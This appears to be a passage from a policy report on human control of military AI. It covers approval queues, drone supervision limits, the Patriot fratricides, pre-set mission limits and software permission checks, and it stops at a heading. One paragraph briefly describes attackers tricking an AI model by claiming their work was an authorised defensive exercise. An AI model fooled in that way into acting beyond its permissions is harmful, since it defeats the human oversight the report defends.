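The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its firmest prohibition is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. It also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In its looser version, the House committee told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive.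 Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, conclude that the steps Congress is taking leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

The framework isn't law, and it may not be enacted in its June form. The House and Senate both released new versions of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they still disagreed on parts of it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy in unmanned ships and on autonomous defences against small drones. These vehicles and weapons are easier to define than the software that prepares a decision.

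A statute would also be harder to ignore than internal guidance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. According to officials cited in that report, the AI weapons and projects the Pentagon is building don't always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The projects the watchdog surveyed included target recognition, one of the earliest steps toward a strike.

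Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an organisation to expand the use of autonomous systems. Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, mainly to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if it doesn't pass legislation.

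The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly. It contains no rule about who approves an attack or what that person must know, but the command could still influence both. The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command responsible for doctrine and joint training, which teach officers which evidence to look at, when to ask for another option and how long a review should take.

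## The time cost of approving each action

Approving an attack takes time because the approver has to examine the nomination, other nominations may be waiting ahead of it, and messages have to travel between the approver and the weapon. Clearer nomination files can shorten the review and extra approvers can shorten the queue, but neither speeds up messages if an enemy jams the radio.

### Why a queue grows so quickly

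Suppose an approver needs two minutes per nomination on average, and so can clear 30 an hour. Nominations arrive at random, at an average of 27 an hour. A nomination then takes 20 minutes on average from arrival to decision, including 18 minutes of waiting, even though the approver can clear nominations faster than they arrive. Delays build up because nominations sometimes arrive in bunches and some reviews run long, and the approver can't use a quiet spell to work ahead.

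The formula is:

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of nominations the approver can review in an hour and λ is the number that arrive, so the average time is 1/(30 − 27) hours, or 20 minutes. The formula assumes one approver who never takes a break and handles nominations in order of arrival. It also assumes nominations arrive independently, review times vary widely (an exponential distribution), and the pace lasts long enough for the queue to settle. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average would fall to 11 minutes.

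| Nominations per hour | Share of the time the approver is busy | Average time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 21 | 70% | About 7 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The approver's judgement may suffer before the queue looks alarming. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

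At 27 nominations an hour, small changes in the length of a review greatly change the average time to decision. If the approver spends ten more seconds on each nomination, perhaps to open another photograph, the average rises from 20 minutes to about 87. If the approver cuts each review to one minute, the average falls to less than two minutes. An approver with impatient superiors therefore has a strong reason to hurry. Adding a second approver to the same queue would lower the average to about two and a half minutes without shortening any review.

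The delay matters more for a target that can move than for a fixed one such as a bridge. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for an hour on average and could leave at any moment. It would be gone before the decision in about a quarter of cases with one approver and in about 4% with two.

The approver could also take urgent nominations first. If three of the 27 each hour are urgent, those three would get a decision in about four minutes on average, and the rest in 22. But someone has to decide which ones are urgent, and if software does, its ranking affects both the order in which the approver sees targets and how long each one waits.

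### How many drones one person can supervise

Someone who supervises drones in flight has a similar problem, because each drone needs attention repeatedly. Engineers call the number that one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can perform acceptably without help, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. If a drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can handle five such drones (8/2 + 1).

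This assumes that the person turns to each drone the moment it needs them. Cummings and Mitchell add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drone in the example waits three minutes, the fan-out falls to 2.6, so one person can handle only two drones. Cummings and Mitchell regard the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

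In an experiment to measure waiting time, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which version of the software people used. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed help. A request for approval might reduce the longer delay, since it shows the operator which drone needs attention.

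Fan-out also depends heavily on what the person has to do. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviews estimates that range from two small drones, if their automation is reliable, to 12 Tomahawk missiles that fly themselves. Its own estimate for drones attacking air defences is five. Civil aviation researchers reached a similar number. A consultant who attended a presentation of tests at NASA's Langley centre told Aerospace America that the researchers considered more than four aircraft per person problematic, though one of the researchers said the result may not apply to every kind of drone.

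Both formulas treat the vehicles as identical and independent, but those in a military team may not be. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one person directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once.

### Approval or a veto

Supervised operation saves time by limiting the person's role to vetoing the system's actions. Researchers call this "management by exception" and call approving each action "management by consent."

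Requiring human approval gave better results in experiments by Ruff and colleagues in 2002 and 2004, even though it seems slower, at least with a handful of drones. According to the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, people supervising up to four drones performed best, understood the situation best and trusted the system most when they had to approve its solutions before it acted.

The 12-person experiment points the other way. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it more fully. In three versions of the software, the operator had to order each drone to arm and fire. In the fourth, the software did both when its rules allowed, after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto. Operators using the veto version scored highest in the busier of two sessions, but their lead was statistically significant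 only over the lowest-scoring version. That version recommended schedule changes to spread out the work, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Operators made eight wrongful strikes in all, each on a target they had been told by message to leave alone. According to the report's summary, drones destroyed friendly targets more often in the veto version, but the number of wrongful strikes didn't differ significantly between versions, so the results don't support a firm conclusion. Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight strikes happened in the busier session, which offered roughly 36 chances to make this mistake, compared with about 24 in the calmer one. Some operators also made it when they had to give the order to fire themselves.

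A later experiment found almost no difference between the arrangements. Twenty-four aeronautics students checked images in which software with 80% reliability had marked possible threats. They judged 95.5% of the images correctly when they had to approve each one, and 95.6% when the software went ahead after 15 seconds unless they vetoed it. A veto window changes the outcome mainly when people are too busy to use it, and the students averaged less than four seconds per image in both cases, so the 15-second limit probably seldom mattered.

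An operator can also approve an action without really checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues in which operators could accept, reject or replace plans proposed by armed drones. The plans were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, operators attacked more objects that weren't targets.

These simulations were small and used different tasks, so they don't show which arrangement is better in general. But the evidence suggests that giving each person fewer decisions would prevent more mistakes than replacing approval with a veto.

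### Missile defence and the Patriot deaths

Some decisions have to be made in seconds. Systems that protect vehicles from rockets react within milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the American AI policy group ARI, so no one could approve each shot.

Reviewing each action can take too long when a missile arrives quickly or when many drones arrive together. In an invented example, radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre a second. It will arrive in 30 seconds, and a five-second review uses a sixth of that time. A drone detected five kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second will take 100 seconds to arrive, so the same review uses only a twentieth of the time. But if 30 drones arrive together, an approver who spends five seconds on each will reach only 20 of them in time. Approving action against a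 group of drones on the same course with one decision could remove most of the delay caused by this queue.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three people, show that a short time to veto an engagement may offer little protection against mistakes. The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado. ARI puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. These figures may measure different intervals. Cummings and her colleagues also write that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators lacked training. More time with the same displays might not have saved the Tornado's crew.

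After the Tornado was lost, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. A longer policy paper from ARI, drawing on John Hawley's study *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard failed. An officer ordered units to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that this would automatically start an engagement, so he took the step meant to count as approval without realising it. The missile hit an American F/A-18.

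ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defences against incoming munitions. The number comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds couldn't build even a basic understanding of the situation, and they gained little from having more than about seven.

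The proposal's five-second minimum would prevent an instant approval from counting as human judgement. But seeing a car ahead is much easier than working out whether a building is still a barracks, and the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza would easily meet this requirement. ARI says that five seconds is only a minimum and that operators also need training and better displays, though a legal minimum can become normal practice. The exemption for incoming munitions might also cover a Patriot battery that mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

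### When jamming cuts the link

A working radio link usually adds little delay. If a signal takes two seconds each way, it adds four seconds to a 20-minute wait. But if an enemy jams the link, no answer arrives, and a weapon that needs approval at that moment can't attack. ARI considers this the best operational argument for autonomy, but warns that autonomy also removes the person who could stop a mistake.

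Some of the attack drones used in Ukraine can finish an attack alone if the link to the pilot fails. Suppose a pilot marks a military lorry from 500 metres away, the link fails, and the drone flies on at 25 metres a second. It hits the lorry 20 seconds later. This is compatible with per-action approval, because the pilot chose the lorry before losing contact. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside.

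But if the drone loses sight of the lorry and picks another one, nobody has approved the new target. A rule could therefore let a drone finish an attack on a marked target but make it abort if it loses track of that target. This would waste some drones, and it would depend on software that can tell one lorry from another in smoke or poor light.

### Planned strikes on fixed sites

Approval delays matter much less when the target can't move. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time because an actual strike commonly takes several hours. A two-hour review takes less than 3% of the 72-hour air-planning cycle described earlier, and it delays nothing if staff do it while others arrange fuel and escorts. An approver can also look for newly arrived civilians while the aircraft is on its way.

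Approving each action mainly takes staff time. Two-hour reviews of 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or a full working week for 50 people. This is a real expense, but small compared with the cost of the strikes. Comparing old and new satellite images of the naval base at Minab would probably have taken only a small part of that time.

In a passage that ARI quotes, Paul Scharre argues that for many weapons a person could authorise targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay". Nobody has to steer a homing missile after launch, so the person only has to choose its target. The argument applies well to planned strikes, less well to strikes on mobile launchers, and hardly at all to defence against incoming rockets.

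### More targets or longer reviews

Military planners often say that faster war leaves less time for review. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two reasons time can be short. The situation may impose the limit, as when a nuclear missile will land in less than 30 minutes, or commanders may create the pressure themselves by expecting people to keep pace with software.

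In the nuclear case, supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and his co-authors reply that leaders would have to check the AI's warning, which could use up the time saved. If the software saves four minutes and the check takes five, leaders end up with a minute less. But existing systems also raise false alarms that people have to check, so AI would reduce decision time overall only if the extra checking its warnings needed took longer than the time it saved.

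Gaza may be an example of time pressure that commanders create. An Israeli source told +972 Magazine that "there is no time to delve deep into the target", and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. The buildings on the list did not pose a threat that required a response within 30 seconds. If the source's account is right, commanders chose to use the time that software saved to produce more targets.

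An invented example shows how much that choice matters. A team has ten hours to prepare and review targets. Without software, it spends 40 minutes preparing each target and 20 minutes reviewing it. Software cuts preparation to five minutes. One target nomination in ten is wrong, and the table assumes that longer reviews catch more of these errors.

| Use of the time | Targets reviewed | Review of each | Errors caught (assumed) | Wrong targets approved |
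|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 | 20 minutes | 50% | 0.5 |
| Software, longer reviews | 10 | 55 minutes | 80% | 0.2 |
| Software, same reviews | 24 | 20 minutes | 50% | 1.2 |
| Software, shorter reviews | 60 | 5 minutes | 20% | 4.8 |

The same program can cut the number of wrong targets by more than half or multiply it almost tenfold. The team with five-minute reviews also finds 54 real targets instead of nine, which a commander may badly want. But about 8% of the targets it approves are wrong, compared with 2% for the team with the longest reviews. The real figures could be better or worse, since the experiments described earlier didn't measure how review length affects the share of errors caught.

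Amoroso and colleagues recommend better design, clearer responsibility and training against automation bias. These might help reviewers use their time well, but they wouldn't stop a superior from doubling the number of nominations. Limiting how many nominations each reviewer handles in a shift would do more about that.

The argument for speed is stronger when one weapon is used against another. ARI concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that respond at machine speed. In a longer operation, faster approval helps only if the attack is waiting on approval. If the nearest aircraft is two hours away, cutting the review from 25 minutes to five won't bring the strike forward.

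### When a human approver makes results worse

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that some systems work better without a person approving each action. Her examples are ship defences that respond faster than people can and groups of drones that exchange so much information that nobody can follow their behaviour. If such a system is safer without human approval, she argues, it is hard to justify requiring that approval on safety grounds.

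Whether a human reviewer makes results worse can depend on which mistakes matter most. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer stops half of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the right ones, or about 29. The total number of mistakes rises from 20 to about 39, but the reviewer has prevented ten wrongful attacks. That may well be worth 29 missed or delayed strikes if the targets are buildings, but if they are missiles heading for a ship, 29 wrong rejections could sink it.

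People may also catch errors that wouldn't show up in an average. Amoroso and colleagues point to images that fool software but a person would recognise at once. An enemy could create them deliberately, so a system that did better without human review in testing might do worse without it in war. This supports keeping a person involved where there is time to look, but gives little reason to do so for defences that must fire within a second.

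Davidovic also doubts that approval always gives people real control. Developers test a weapon with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display. She imagines testers who distrust the software whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. When the developers remove the misleading detail from the display, testers agree with the software more often and the results improve. The operators' approval then depends in large part on what the developers chose to hide.

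This form of narrowing would look like an improvement in every test. In another town the object might really be a school bus, and the operator would no longer see it. The problem comes from adjusting the display until people agree with the software. Developers could reduce it by including cases where the software is wrong and keeping any detail that helps operators notice the errors.

Her last argument is that approving one target may not differ morally from defining a class of targets in advance, if the information is equally good. She may be right in principle, but the information is often worse when the decision is made earlier. Someone who approves a strike on a lorry can see the street as it is now, while someone who authorised attacks on lorries an hour ago had to guess who would be there.

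## Limits on area, time and target type set before a mission

Even when people can't approve each attack, they can decide before launch where, when and against what a weapon may attack, and which attacks need a person's permission. These limits are stored in the weapon, so jamming can't block them, and people don't have to set them in seconds. But people must set them using older information than they would have at the time of the attack.

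Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues for setting these limits before a mission in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He says the war in Ukraine has left human approval of each action "effectively dead", because it needs a radio link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention. That claim is too sweeping, and he concedes that enemies cannot jam the link to fibre-optic drones and that deliberate approval still works in calmer places.

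### Maps that limit autonomy

In Carey's proposal, commanders divide the battlefield into cells. They classify the risk in each cell, set the highest level of autonomy allowed there, and decide when that permission ends. Each drone has a certified rating for how well it can carry out a given set of instructions. Staff load the map before launch, and the drone checks its position and the time against the map during the flight.

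In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. A drone that crosses into another cell switches to that cell's rules without waiting for a message. If it leaves the approved area or its time runs out, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

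Enforcing an area limit depends on the drone having an accurate position. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone must estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows. Carey would not let it act alone once the error is too large for the cell. Suppose a cell is two kilometres square and the drone's estimated position could be wrong by up to 300 metres. The drone is certain to be inside the cell only when that estimate is at least 300 metres from every edge, which leaves a square 1.4 kilometres wide, or 49% of the cell's area.

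Armies already use similar measures, such as kill boxes, map areas that commanders open and close to attacks at set times. Carey's version would record who drew each boundary, when, and how long it applied. After a mistake, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly, which is easier to answer than whether an operator really thought during a five-second approval.

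### Hold, tight and free

Air-defence units work under one of three standing orders, called weapons control statuses, which the Army Study Guide defines for the US Army. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at any aircraft they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. An area air defence commander sets the status and can delegate that authority to lower levels, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025).

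The weapons control status mostly determines what happens to unidentified aircraft. Suppose a radar tracks 60 hostile aircraft, ten friendly ones and 30 that nobody can identify. Weapons tight permits attacks only on the 60 hostile aircraft, while weapons free also permits attacks on the 30 unidentified ones. The definitions have no separate category for civilians, so an airliner that fails to identify itself counts as "not friendly", and other rules have to protect it.

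The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. Commanders could set weapons tight or weapons free against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a war, where it argues there would be little civilian traffic. In a city such as Tehran, weapons hold would require a person to authorise each attack. The essay responds to people who distrust commanders with this power by pointing out that commanders already set these statuses for human crews and are responsible for the results. That is a reasonable answer about responsibility, but a human crew under weapons free can still pause when something looks wrong, whereas an autonomous weapon will pause only if its designers foresaw that kind of problem.

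Weapons hold would also need a new definition of self-defence. A soldier may shoot to save a life, but it is less obvious that an uncrewed drone should attack someone to prevent its own destruction.

### Directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which people would set out beforehand what they want an autonomous system to do when it is out of contact or acts too fast for them to follow. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients tell doctors what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

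A team of commanders, lawyers, technical specialists and simulation experts would prepare it in roughly this order:

1. The team collects what it knows about the terrain, weather, enemy and its own forces.
2. It runs the mission in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow each decision.
3. It writes down which actions the system may take and what conditions trigger them, along with the commander's goals and tolerance for risk.
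4. The commander signs the directive and takes responsibility for it.
5. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within them and keeps a record for the commander.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody discussed. She replies that designers can restrict what a machine does, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. This removes one source of failure, but keeping to the instructions doesn't help if the situation has changed. Her comparison with patient consent is more useful. A patient's consent is doubtful if the doctor withheld important facts, and she argues that a commander given only partial information can't take full moral responsibility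 for a directive either.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same main title, uses the phrase differently. It starts from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. In its fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to send a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour while it is under way.

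It would be dangerous for a weapon to gain more freedom than its commander had granted when it lost its radio link, though most people would want an ambulance to work that way. Carey's drones instead become more restricted when their permission runs out. Any limit therefore needs a second instruction saying what the system does when it reaches the limit and nobody answers.

### Software that checks permission

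A limit also needs something to enforce it. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in June 2026, wants a separate mechanism to check each proposed action before the system carries it out. Low-stakes actions, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead automatically. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort unless it received authorisation.

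He puts the check outside the AI model because people can trick models. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. An outside check would be harder to trick, but it could still receive a wrong label. If the model wrongly reports a military lorry and the checker has no sensor of its own, the checker will accept the lorry as a permitted type of target.

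Oktenli also warns that actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. For example, a drone might have permission to move closer to a vehicle, follow it and keep watching it. After doing all three, it may not have enough power left to fly home, so its only options are to attack or crash.

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, he proposes that a weapon's permission to attack should shrink at once when evidence gets worse and return slowly when it improves. Otherwise an enemy could switch a jammer on and off until the weapon received one good reading and began attacking again.

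Suppose a jammed sensor checks its signal once a second and wrongly reports it as clean 10% of the time, at random. If one clean reading restores permission, the weapon has a 99.8% chance of regaining it within a minute. If it needs five clean readings in a row, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. An enemy who can fake a steady signal for five seconds would defeat this rule, which is a good reason to require confirmation from a different sensor or an operator, as Oktenli suggests.

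One objection is that enemies will jam constantly to protect themselves. Oktenli answers that a weapon that loses permission to attack can still navigate, track a target, relay data or return. It would remain partly useful, but the enemy would still have stopped the attack. He is right that letting the weapon attack anyway would be worse where civilians may be present, because it would be relying on evidence its designers had already judged inadequate.

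*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by treating a mission plan as a legal instrument that software evaluates while the system operates. Someone would still have to write clauses precise enough for a machine to apply.

### Deveraux's four requirements

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, focuses on the people who launch autonomous weapons. He organises his proposals under four headings:

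- **Certification:** The people who plan and operate the weapons pass a dedicated course that includes simulated missions.
- **Authority:** Rules state which commander may launch each weapon. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, and a battalion some of the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** Staff complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
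- **Accountability:** Units report and investigate unintended attacks, and the military keeps a database of them, much as it does for aviation accidents.

Deveraux wants American policy to state that planning by a trained and certified staff amounts to appropriate human judgement. He argues that a person is always in the loop, because people design every weapon and choose when and where to use it. That is also true of careless launches, so it doesn't distinguish them from careful ones. The checklist is more helpful, provided that a commander can fail it. If staff set a four-hour time limit, for example, someone should have to explain why two hours wouldn't be enough.

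### A four-hour drone mission

In a hypothetical mission, a brigade wants to cut an enemy unit's supplies. Its staff plan to send six single-use attack drones over a zone five kilometres by four, from 06:00 to 10:00. The drones may attack only military cargo lorries. At 05:00 a reconnaissance flight sees no civilians on the road, so the commander classifies the zone as low risk and orders "weapons tight". The drones can then attack any lorry that their software identifies as military.

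At first the limits work well. At 07:00 three drones destroy three military lorries in the middle of the zone. At 07:20 another lorry is 400 metres from the edge of the zone and driving towards it at 20 metres a second. It will leave in 20 seconds and the nearest drone needs 30 to reach it, so the drone doesn't attack. If nothing else happened, the other three drones would fly home at 10:00.

But at 07:45 a bridge outside the zone collapses, and police send traffic down the supply road. At 08:30 a convoy of 12 civilian lorries carrying families enters the zone. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so the staff can't call off the drones.

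| Check | Military lorries, 07:00 | Civilian convoy, 08:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the zone? | Yes | Yes |
| Inside the time window? | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors and navigation working? | Yes | Yes |
| Identified as a military lorry? | Yes, correctly | Possibly, and wrongly |
| Attack permitted? | Yes | Yes, if the software makes that mistake |

Suppose the software mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for military ones. If the staff expected one civilian lorry an hour, the chance of at least one mistake during the whole mission was about 19%. With the convoy alone, the chance of at least one mistake within a few minutes is 46% if the errors are independent. If all 12 lorries are the same model, the software may get all of them right or all of them wrong. The drones are performing as well as they did in testing, but the families now face a much greater risk than the commander accepted.

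One of Deveraux's examples shows how a sensible restriction could make this worse. He suggests allowing drones watching an enemy supply route to attack only when three or more vehicles are present. That would protect a farmer driving alone, but families fleeing together would meet the condition.

Permission that expired sooner might have saved the convoy. With hourly renewals, the staff would have had 15 minutes after the bridge collapsed to hear the news and refuse the 08:00 renewal. However, if jamming blocked that renewal, the drones would also stop attacking at 08:00, even on a day when the road stayed empty. The staff could instead forbid attacks on any group containing a bus or a car, but the enemy might then add a bus to every supply convoy.

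### Choices inside the boundary

The limits define which attacks are allowed, and the software chooses among them. Suppose nine military lorries had been in the zone at 07:00. The six drones, attacking one lorry each, could have attacked 84 different sets of six. The commander approved all 84 at once, and the software's ranking would have determined which lorries and drivers survived.

The software may also choose where the drones wait. If most lorries pass a junction beside a village market, software that maximises the expected number of lorries destroyed may keep all six drones there. This would comply with every limit but expose far more civilians to danger than waiting over an empty stretch of road. A commander who noticed could exclude the village from the zone, but the mission plan might not show where the drones would wait.

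These choices often come from software that coordinates the whole group, which CSIS calls the orchestration layer. A boundary stored in each drone restricts where that drone attacks, but not how the software divides drones between zones. If the software assigns all six drones to the supply road until 10:00, a commander who needs one elsewhere at 08:00 may have none left.

When limits are set in advance, the commander may never see how the software ranks targets or positions the drones. Further limits, such as a maximum number of attacks or a minimum distance from houses, would help because they restrict the software's choices without requiring a radio link.

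### Wide limits and narrow limits

Limits on area work best when everything inside the area is a lawful target. Deveraux cites a 2018 American paper for the UN that gives the example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares it to artillery fire on the same ground. In such cases, the boundary largely separates soldiers from civilians. Testers can also fly a drone up to a boundary hundreds of times and count how often it stops, but they can't easily measure whether an operator gave an approval real thought.

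A limit on target type is harder to trust because the drone has to recognise the target. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence in an enemy truck when fog makes every vehicle look like one, or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels. Air-defence radars and tracked vehicles are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. Deveraux considers restricting autonomous weapons to such targets, and also banning attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, but he worries that sweeping rules would make the weapons less useful. Such rules would certainly have ruled out the mission against the lorries, but that mission is a fairly good argument for them because lorries can resemble civilian vehicles.

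Very wide limits give almost no guidance. For a major war with no civilians nearby, The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* suggests an authority as broad as "Identify and destroy targets in [defined area]." That may be acceptable when the area is a trench line, but a commander who gives the same authority for a province has approved attacks on people and places that nobody on the staff has looked at.

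The risk grows with both area and time:

expected mistakes = civilian lorries per square kilometre per hour × area × hours × error rate

In the invented mission, before the bridge collapsed, this gives 0.05 × 20 × 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 mistakes. Doubling both the area and the time raises the number to 0.8. American defence leaders had a similar worry about the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that could search for its own targets. According to Deveraux, who relies on former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, it passed its tests, but the military never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

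Narrow limits reduce that risk but take staff time. Dividing the 20-square-kilometre zone into cells 500 metres across produces 80 cells. If someone must renew each cell every hour, the four-hour mission needs 320 decisions. At two minutes each, those decisions would take more than ten and a half hours, so the limits would reintroduce before launch the delay they were supposed to remove.

Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying map cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decision. The commander would then again be approving a machine's proposals, this time about places. If the software marks a cell as empty because no sensor has looked at it, the commander can't tell from the map that the cell was never checked.

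## Writing a commander's intent into the software

Even with limits on area, time and target type, the software still chooses among the permitted attacks. Commanders guide such choices by human subordinates with a *commander's intent*, a statement of an operation's purpose, desired result and limits that subordinates can follow when the plan fails. Some researchers and Pentagon programmes aim to give software similar guidance by encoding intent as constraints, weights or learned preferences.

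### The case for building preferences in

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article for Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that human approval of each strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that limit the approver's choices. Requiring approval of every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive. They conclude that people should build their preferences into the software beforehand, so that human choices limit the automated decisions.

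The evidence from targeting lists and air planning supports the first step of this argument. The second step applies less widely, because people usually have hours to review a planned strike on a fixed site. Even if both steps are right, a military could use encoded intent to shape the list of options and still have a person approve the attack.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) demanded "immediate human evaluation and approval" for choosing and engaging targets. They accepted the resulting delay because they thought only people could assess proportionality. Eight months later they called the standard requirement for human approval "as obvious as it is wrong", without explaining why they had changed their minds.

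### Behaviour as a spectrum

Annett and Giordano call their model SYNTHComm. It borrows from signal processing, in which engineers split a sound into slow vibrations (low notes) and fast ones (high notes). The model has three parts:

- A(ƒ) is the system's behaviour at each frequency ƒ. Slow components carry lasting matters such as commander's intent and policy constraints, and fast components are reactions to local conditions.
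- W(ƒ) is a weighting that strengthens or weakens each component according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions.
- S(ƒ) is the governed output, which results from applying W(ƒ) to A(ƒ).

The simplest reading is multiplication, S(ƒ) = W(ƒ) × A(ƒ), as in a music player's equaliser. Suppose a drone's course combines a slow northward drift of strength 10 and rapid swerves of strength 4. Weighting slow components by 1 and fast ones by 0.5 leaves the drift at 10 and cuts the swerves to 2. The drone keeps heading for its objective but reacts less to what it meets on the way.

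The article describes no implementation or test. It also defines S(ƒ) as the system's realised behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the figure caption. An engineer would need to know which is meant, because behaviour is a result to measure, while constraints are an input that somebody has to write. According to the caption, influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. Human guidance might then be weakest when something unexpected happens, such as families turning onto a supply road.

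A bigger problem is that frequency can't express a prohibition. Suppose two drones each fire one missile at noon, one at an ammunition depot and the other at a hospital. If the signal records only when each drone fires, the two signals are identical and have the same spectrum, so every W(ƒ) has the same effect on both. Weakening the signal doesn't help either, because a drone can't fire half a missile. Speed is also a poor guide to what is permitted. An army can break the law slowly, by starving a town's civilians over several months, and a drone is right to break off an attack quickly when a child appears.

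Annett and Giordano could reply that a policy constraint counts as slow because the rule rarely changes. Sorting instructions by how often someone should update them is sensible, but it doesn't specify which actions break the rule. The "structured constraints" they mention alongside the weights would have to specify those actions.

Researchers are now adding fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, to software that represents a commander's intent. The software could then rate the statement "this lorry is civilian" as 0.3 true. But it must still either attack the lorry or leave it alone, so someone has to choose the rating at which it holds fire.

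### Rules that can block an attack

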